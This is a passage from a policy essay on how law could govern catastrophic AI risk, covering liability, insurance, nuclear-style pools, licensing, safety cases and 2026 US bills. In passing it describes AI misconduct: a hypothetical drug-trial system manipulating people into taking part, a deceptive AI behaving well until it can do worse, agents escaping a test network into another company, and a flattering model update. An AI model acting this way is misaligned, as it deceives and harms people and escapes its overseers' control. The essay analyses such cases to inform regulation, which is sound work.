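A high standard is the hardest of these to fix, because neither rule gives this developer a financial reason to spend more than $50 million a year. The same limit weakens another of Ramakrishnan's examples, in which a developer with $5 billion might cause $200 billion of harm. The chance of that harm is 2% with no safety programme, 1% with a basic one costing $10 million, 0.5% with an advanced one costing $50 million, and 0.1% with a comprehensive one costing $200 million. He says a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either the advanced or the comprehensive programme.

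He is right about the advanced programme if courts accept it as reasonable care. It costs $50 million, while the basic programme costs $60 million, including the $50 million the developer would still expect to pay in damages. But even with no programme at all, the developer expects to pay only $100 million in damages, so it would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive one, although that is the best choice for society. Managers who badly want their company to survive might spend more than these sums suggest, though not because of the law.

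### Damages for near misses

Weil favours strict liability, but in *Your AI Breaks It?* he accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter disasters too large for the company to pay for. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would make the company pay for their injuries and also for the risk it took by using a system that would deceive people.

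This works better the more near misses there are for each disaster. If there are 1,000, the developer in the $1 trillion example can expect one a year, and punitive damages of $1 billion each time would make it pay for all the expected harm. If there are only ten, it can expect one every 100 years, and the damages would have to be $100 billion each time, twice what it has. With $50 billion, it could cover the expected harm only if there were at least about 20 near misses for each disaster. Weil concedes that his proposal would do little if near misses are rare, and that a deceptive AI might behave well until it had a chance to do something far more serious.

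Current American law is also an obstacle. In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits them in proportion to the victim's compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. A break-in that cost its victim $10 million would therefore usually support less than $100 million in punitive damages, far short of $1 billion.

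Juries would also have to estimate a risk that experts disagree about. Weil replies that their estimates can be rough as long as they are not biased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. But a jury that has just heard about a frightening incident may well be biased. The proposal would also give developers another reason to hide near misses. OpenAI might have been slower to disclose its role in the Hugging Face break-in if a $1 billion award had been likely.

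### What insurers cover now

Insurance could let victims collect more than a developer owns. Many existing policies cover some AI losses because they do not exclude them. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks a cyber or property policy might pay when an AI failure at a logistics company disrupts supplies. Trout found that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen up to 2025, such as losses from invented facts or copyright violations.

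Insurers have started to close these gaps. ISO, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from a business's general liability policy, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The insurer Berkley has a wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In July it was unclear how many insurers would adopt the ISO wording, and some may prefer to charge extra for AI risks. By November exclusions were spreading, according to Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026). State regulators had approved over 41% of insurers' requests and rejected less than 1%, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from Big “I”, an association of insurance agents.

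Companies can buy only limited insurance against catastrophes. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and estimates that the most cover any company can buy is about $20 billion. When Anthropic prepared to go public in October 2026, it warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Its insurance had not fully covered even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

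### Making developers buy insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against harm it would never have to pay for, so some people want to make insurance compulsory. The company would then pay a premium every year, even if the loss it covers is remote. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the dangers. Their premiums would be based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of their own.

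If the $50 billion developer had to buy another $20 billion of cover, victims could collect $70 billion. Under strict liability, the $40 million precautions would then save it $35 million a year ($25 million in expected payouts and $10 million in premiums), which is still slightly less than they cost. To break even, the developer would need $30 billion of cover, 50% more than Trout's estimate of the maximum. Insurance would make a much bigger difference to a start-up with $5 billion, because $20 billion of cover would raise what victims could collect from $5 billion to $25 billion.

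Some evidence from oil drilling suggests that such requirements work. Texas required oil and gas companies to carry a form of insurance, which made it harder for them to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small companies' environmental record improved substantially, and they produced less. But their accidents were much smaller and better understood than an AI catastrophe would be.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Insurers can counter this by inspecting their customers and charging careless ones more, but they do not always do it well. Trout describes car insurers that jointly fund research and publish crash-safety ratings. He also cites insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to hide information that might help someone sue them.

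He concludes that insurers do the most to reduce rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a model escaping during testing and committing serious cybercrimes. They help less when a faulty product hurts a customer, because complaints and lost sales already give the company a reason to improve it. Compulsory insurance is therefore most useful for the accidents that best fit the view of AI safety as a distinct hazard class.

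Trout would require only a few major developers to insure, and only against catastrophes. A single specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers, would cover them all. It could pay for safety research without a competing insurer benefiting for free. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which might gain from such a law, although he says it did not fund his research.

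Pricing the cover would be difficult because AI has no long record of catastrophes. Nuclear insurers have a similar problem, so they use engineers' models of how an accident could happen. Such models are harder to build for AI systems, which even their developers only partly understand. If the insurer could not tell whether a precaution worked, it would have no basis for lowering the premium, and the insurance would give the developer no financial reason to take it.

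### The nuclear model

Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1957, when companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because one accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act channels claims to the operator's insurance, even if a supplier caused the accident, and limits the total that the industry has to pay. After a serious release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims need not prove carelessness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, gives the current amounts in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

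| Source of money | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| About $158 million for each of 95 reactors, paid by their owners after an accident | About $15 billion |
| A surcharge of up to 5% on the owners' payments | About $750 million |
| Further relief | Congress decides |

Private insurance and the reactor owners' payments together total a little over $16 billion. The average premium for the private insurance was only about $1.5 million per site in 2025. The owners' payments could arrive slowly. An earlier Congressional Research Service report put the annual limit at $24.7 million per reactor, and at that rate full payment would take more than six years.

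Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, including legal costs, and they advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. No American accident has used up the first layer of insurance, so the rest of the system is untested, and it might not cover a much larger accident. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including the clean-up, at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

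Trout would adapt this model for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a limit. Weil objects that a limit makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He says regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so liability isn't needed for that purpose. Nobody yet knows how to write equivalent rules for frontier AI, so he wants developers to treat the whole danger as a threat to their profits.

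Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a liability limit well above the company's assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. This is true for a start-up with $5 billion in assets and a limit of $20 billion. But the same limit would protect most of the assets of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has net assets in the hundreds of billions. A limit for AI would therefore have to rise with the size of the company, or apply only to the insurance and leave the company's own assets at risk.

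Sharing the cost among competitors helps victims but has a similar drawback, because most of the money comes from companies that did not cause the accident. The nuclear industry partly solved this by having companies watch one another. The mutual that insures nuclear plants' own property requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. The institute once told a utility's board and the NRC that two of the utility's top executives had ignored warnings, which helped force them out.

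Trout treats this as a success, and it probably is, but the industry set up the institute only after Three Mile Island, when Price-Anderson was 22 years old. The NRC was also inspecting the plants, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement came from insurance. AI developers might find it harder to inspect one another, because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods.

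*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civil nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. The parallel works well for a model running in its developer's data centre, where there is an obvious operator to insure, but poorly for open weights, which have no single operator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that people may also disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but if a criminal combines several models with ordinary hacking tools, insurers could argue for years about whether AI caused the damage.

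Insurers are now excluding AI from their policies, and no other system replaces the cover they remove. American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents as well, but the Price-Anderson system pays for those.

No pool could cover the worst outcomes. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). If such a disaster killed everyone or destroyed the courts, nobody could collect damages, so the law would have to apply beforehand, for instance by requiring permission to build or release a model.

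## Licences and approval before release

A licensing rule applies before anyone gets hurt, but existing licences permit different things. An American explosives permit lets a named company hold dynamite. A drug approval lets a manufacturer sell one medicine for a particular use, and a type certificate approves the design of an aircraft. A government that wanted to license frontier AI would first have to decide what the licence would permit.

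### What the licence covers

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues set out an early version of the idea that governments could require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. Either licence could cover the activity or the company.

- A developer. Officials examine a company's security, staff and procedures, much as they do for a bank. The licence stays useful when the company replaces its models every few months, but a well-run company can still train a dangerous model.
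- A training run. Officials can insist on good security before there is anything to steal, but they have to decide before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.
- A model. Officials can test what it does, though an update may make their results out of date.
- A release. This matters most for open weights, because the developer cannot take them back. It does nothing about harm that happens earlier.
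- Possession of the weights. The duty follows the weights from holder to holder, as it does with dynamite, so it also covers a cloud company or a customer with a copy. Nobody could enforce it once the weights were on the open internet.

Lawmakers could also control computing equipment. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, but they cannot count copies of a file.

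Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why a licence for release might not be enough. Someone can steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also use models internally and show them to paid testers, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company may never release a model, but use it to invent products that it then sells. A development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They compared such a licence to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs before it can fly in the United States.

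They also thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate, and that it might be excessive for the systems of 2023. That condition is much closer to being met now that OpenAI's models can take over a hardened test network for a few hundred dollars, at least with their safeguards off.

### One model under three sets of rules

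Suppose a company finishes training a model in January. The model writes good software and can also break into poorly defended networks. The company's engineers start using it in February. The company plans to sell it to the public as a chatbot in June and update it in August. In October a thief copies the weights.

The table shows how three kinds of rule would apply to the model. The first is a simple version of self-certification that begins at the point of sale. The other two draw on drug approval and explosives permits.

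| | Self-certified conformity | Drug-style approval | Explosives-style licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone checks | The company's tests against a published standard | Evidence that the model works for a stated use and that its benefits outweigh its risks | The staff, security and records of whoever holds the weights |
| Who checks | The company | A government agency | Government inspectors |
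| When | Before the June release | Before trials on outsiders, then before release | Before the company has the weights, then at inspections |
| Staff use in February | Not covered | Not covered, unless it counts as a trial | Covered |
| Update in August | The company decides whether to repeat its checks | A new application if the change is significant | No new permission, unless the model becomes more dangerous |
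| Theft in October | Perhaps a fine, if the standard covered security | Little effect on the approval | A report within a day, and perhaps the loss of the licence |

Self-certification is the only one of the three options that would let the company keep to its timetable and the only one that doesn't require agreement from anyone outside the company.

Drug-style approval would probably delay both the model's release and its updates. The FDA's usual target for reviewing a new drug is about ten months. If an AI regulator took as long and started in January, the public would get the model in November, a month after the thief got it. The August update would also have to wait, even if it fixed a fault. A regulator could approve small changes quickly, but it would need a rule for deciding which changes are small, and the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering had looked routine.

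The explosives-style licence deals best with what happened in February and October. Inspectors could forbid the company to run the model on a computer with a route to the internet, even if it never planned to sell anything. But the licence would do little about what the chatbot tells customers. Customers never hold the weights, so the company would not need a permit to sell them access, and no inspector would check whether the model encourages a suicidal teenager. Publishing the weights would be illegal, because it would give the controlled material to millions of unlicensed people.

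Drug-style approval mainly protects users, while an explosives-style licence mainly protects people who don't use the product. A government that wants to protect both groups would need elements of each.

### Arguments for permission

The simplest argument for requiring a licence before release is that some mistakes are irreversible. Nobody can recall published weights, compensation cannot bring back the dead, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Licensing lets officials refuse a release while they can still prevent the harm.

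Another argument for licensing is that developers know things about their systems that other people don't. Liability can discourage a company from looking for dangers. A licensing requirement can give it a reason to look, because an applicant with no test results does not get a licence. Developers would still have a reason to choose tests that make their systems look safe, so officials would need the power to run their own.

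Approval requirements can also cover companies' internal use of models, which most product rules miss. In September 2026, after that summer's incidents, more than a dozen organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to the US Senate. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, they asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". They did not ask for a licence by name, but they said the government should set binding standards because technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules".

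### Arguments against it

The strongest objection is that there is no agreed test for whether a model is safe. An inspector can measure the thickness of an explosives magazine's walls, but a tester who finds no problems in a model may have run the wrong tests. None of OpenAI's automated tests for the GPT-4o update tracked sycophancy, so an official who ran the same tests would have approved it.

If dangerous models are rare, even a fairly good test would fail many safe ones. Suppose that two in every 100 models are dangerous enough to stop, and that the test catches 90% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 applications, the regulator would rightly refuse an average of 1.8 and wrongly refuse 9.8. If each wrong refusal costs the public $500 million in lost benefits, the total is $4.9 billion, so the test is worth using only if stopping a dangerous model prevents more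 than about $2.7 billion of harm. The harm from a pandemic would easily exceed that, while the harm from most fraud would not, which supports reserving licences for models that could cause a catastrophe.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell compare AI regulation with drug approval. They describe approval regulation as a system in which the government requires experiments and decides whether to permit a product based on the results. They argue that simply copying the drug system would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are too uncertain to estimate their probability reliably. Many companies also share the work of building and using a model, whereas a single manufacturer normally applies for a drug's approval. They leave approval open as an option for AI and think that better testing and experience with milder rules could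 make it more workable.

A second worry is that licences protect large companies from competition. If an application costs $20 million, it takes 0.2% of the annual budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that spends $100 million. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggest subsidies for smaller applicants. They also warn that officials who know less than the companies may end up serving the companies' interests, and propose safeguards such as a waiting period before people move between the regulator and the industry.

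The licence does not cover every developer. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If an American company has to wait ten months for approval, and a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model after seven, criminals get the foreign model three months before the American one goes on sale. The delay would have kept a useful tool from defenders without benefiting them. This is a good argument against long reviews but a poor one against secure storage, since criminals would get a stolen model even sooner.

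In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer making hospitals and power grids more resilient to restricting models. They also warn that keeping advanced AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. They are right that a licence cannot replace a hospital's repairs, but it could give the hospital time to make them, though the calculation above suggests that time may be short.

Anderljung and colleagues also warn that rules written too early may lock in the wrong requirements or burden safety research. An agency that began licensing models in 2023 might well have focused on what chatbots say and written no rules for agents that break out of their test environments.

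### Safety cases

A regulator could also require a developer to submit a safety case instead of passing a standard test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

For a hacking test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the main claim might be that the agents cannot harm anyone outside the company. The developer would have to support it with narrower claims:

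1. The test computers have no route to the internet.
2. If a route appears, a monitor that the agents cannot switch off will detect it.
3. Staff will then stop the test before an agent can do any damage.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a network survey, an attempt by hired hackers to disable the monitor, and a timed drill. A reviewer looks for the weakest claim. In OpenAI's case, the first claim was false because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. The third would have failed too, because OpenAI took nine days to learn of its agents' first break-in at another company.

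A safety case suits a technology without agreed tests, because the developer can change its argument as models change. It also offers a better way to review an update, which is to check which of its claims the update affects. But the developer writes the argument and knows what conclusion it wants. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the document was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The value of a safety case therefore depends on having a reviewer who can understand it and is free to reject it.

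### American laws and bills

No American state or federal law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, and the main proposals of 2026 mostly avoid requiring one.

| Measure | Who needs permission | Who could stop a model | Closest frame | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Nobody, under these laws | Mostly neither, as they rely on disclosure | Enacted |
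| FRONTIER Act | The auditors | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Mixed | Not enacted |
| Emergency shutdown bill | Nobody | The Department of Homeland Security, in an emergency | Hazard | Not enacted |
| Senate draft | Nobody | The government, before release | Mixed | Talks stalled in September |

California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A company has to disclose how it manages severe risks, but officials do not have to agree that it manages them well. These disclosures are useful to insurers, journalists and victims' lawyers, and may make it easier to prove that a company made a false promise. But a developer could publish a poor plan, follow it and still release whatever it liked.

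California may go further. On 18 November its government published recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The article also argues that proposals for emergency shutdowns, in California and in Congress, leave the triggers undefined and rely on untested controls. None of these proposals was law when the article appeared on 23 November.

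### Licensing the auditors

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. It grew out of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

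The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places greater duties on larger companies, in three tiers described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks no later than the day it deploys the model, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit.
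- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license the auditors that verify AI models, but not the developers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it will test models. An auditor would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose it if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. These rules would give auditors a strong reason to report problems and would let testing methods change without a new law. But developers would still choose and presumably pay their auditors, a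 familiar problem in finance. The bill would require Congress's audit agency to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent.

The bill oddly defines precautions as "good enough" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The risk-utility test in product law also weighs risks against benefits, but it compares a product with a safer version of itself. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits with $10 billion of expected catastrophic harm, and a $1 billion precaution would remove $8 billion of the harm. A jury applying the risk-utility test could find that leaving out the precaution was a design defect. Under the bill's definition, the model is already acceptable because its benefits exceed its expected harm. The definition is a weak starting point, though the Under Secretary could write stricter minimum requirements for the safety frameworks.

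A laboratory that spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would have no revenue, so unless it belonged to a larger group, the tiers would exempt it from the duties to publish a framework and have an audit. Product law also misses this kind of internal work. The Under Secretary must consider improvements in efficiency when reviewing the thresholds, but the bill allows only increases. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to legislate again to cover them.

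The bill handles updates and open weights better. Publishing the weights, allowing customers to fine-tune a model or adding a feature can all count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new report if it means catastrophic risk must be reassessed. But giving a model to an outsider mainly for testing does not count as deployment, so a poorly vetted tester could receive a copy before the report was due.

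Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, because losing control of a model is a critical safety incident even if nobody is harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, notes that the reporting deadline is 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft, and that officials would see a great deal but could act only on large events. To suspend a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The break-in came nowhere near that threshold, although a Secretary might have argued that the next one could reach it.

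If the Secretary made such a finding, an order could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas under licensing the applicant has to justify itself. Placing the burden of proof on the Secretary protects companies from an overcautious official, but it also favours the developer when the evidence is uncertain.

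The bill would stop states from setting their own requirements for frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, and it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would leave general law in place, so passing an audit would not by itself protect a developer from a negligence claim.

In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models and was pressing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By early September, LegiScan's record of the bill showed no action beyond its referral to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed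 when this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Power to stop a model

The federal government has already interrupted one release without a licensing law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company, officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so everyone lost access until the department lifted the controls later that month. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts the episode. Export law was poorly suited to this purpose, and a clearer legal power might have led to a narrower order.

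Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the bill in that article two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Companies would have to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. A company without this ability would risk a fine of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an order would risk up to $20 million a day. A federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

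This follows the hazard frame, since nobody would have to show that the model was faulty. It resembles an emergency stop on a machine more than a permit. The switch would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI did not know until 19 July that anything needed stopping. It would also be useless for published weights. Requiring one is still worthwhile, since a company that has never tried to stop its model may only find out how difficult that is during an emergency.

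Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would have given developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would have let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company whose model was blocked could go to court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, names the negotiators as Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and says they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Reuters (2026), in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, reports that the negotiators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

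The duty of care comes from ordinary injury law, while the power to block a release is closer to drug approval. But a power to block is weaker than a licence, because a model goes on sale if an understaffed regulator does nothing, whereas a drug stays off the market until its regulator approves it. This is a practical concern, since the European Union's AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit when its powers began.

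The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had also been pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

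### After the elections

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes plans that draw on both frames, though none of them, as reported, amounts to a licence. Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and wants a law making clear that companies can be responsible when their AI systems act harmfully. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI developers.

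Democrats had already shown interest in both approaches on a single day in October. One House Democrat published a draft to make it easier for victims to sue developers, while the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Some Republicans are involved too. On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline for AI safety legislation, but not yet a bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

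President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so it would need many Republicans. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks a crisis could also build enough support, and that the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate". *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that voters backed AI rules in the midterms and that Democrats cannot wait for the next presidential election.

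A law passed just after a disaster might well be stricter than one written now, but it might also be worse, because Congress would be rushing to decide what to license.

### Assessors inside the companies

Developers currently decide how much outside checking to accept. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. The earlier review matters because it covers internal use, which neither self-certification at the point of sale nor drug-style approval would cover. But OpenAI's own staff decide whether the model passes, and the company can change the procedure.

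Outsiders also have some access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

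These assessors may notice things that a licensing official would miss, such as staff ignoring an alarm, because they work in the building for months while the official sees only what the company wrote in its application. OpenAI's early warnings in May 2026 never reached the people who needed them, and an assessor with wide access might have connected them.

The comparison with banks fails when an assessor finds something serious. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to stop an activity, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner. METR can publish a worrying report, but Anthropic can still release the model or end the arrangement. ARI wrote in its letter that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

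The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to give a licensed assessor access to unredacted records at any time. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Below that very high threshold, the developer would still decide whether to release the model.
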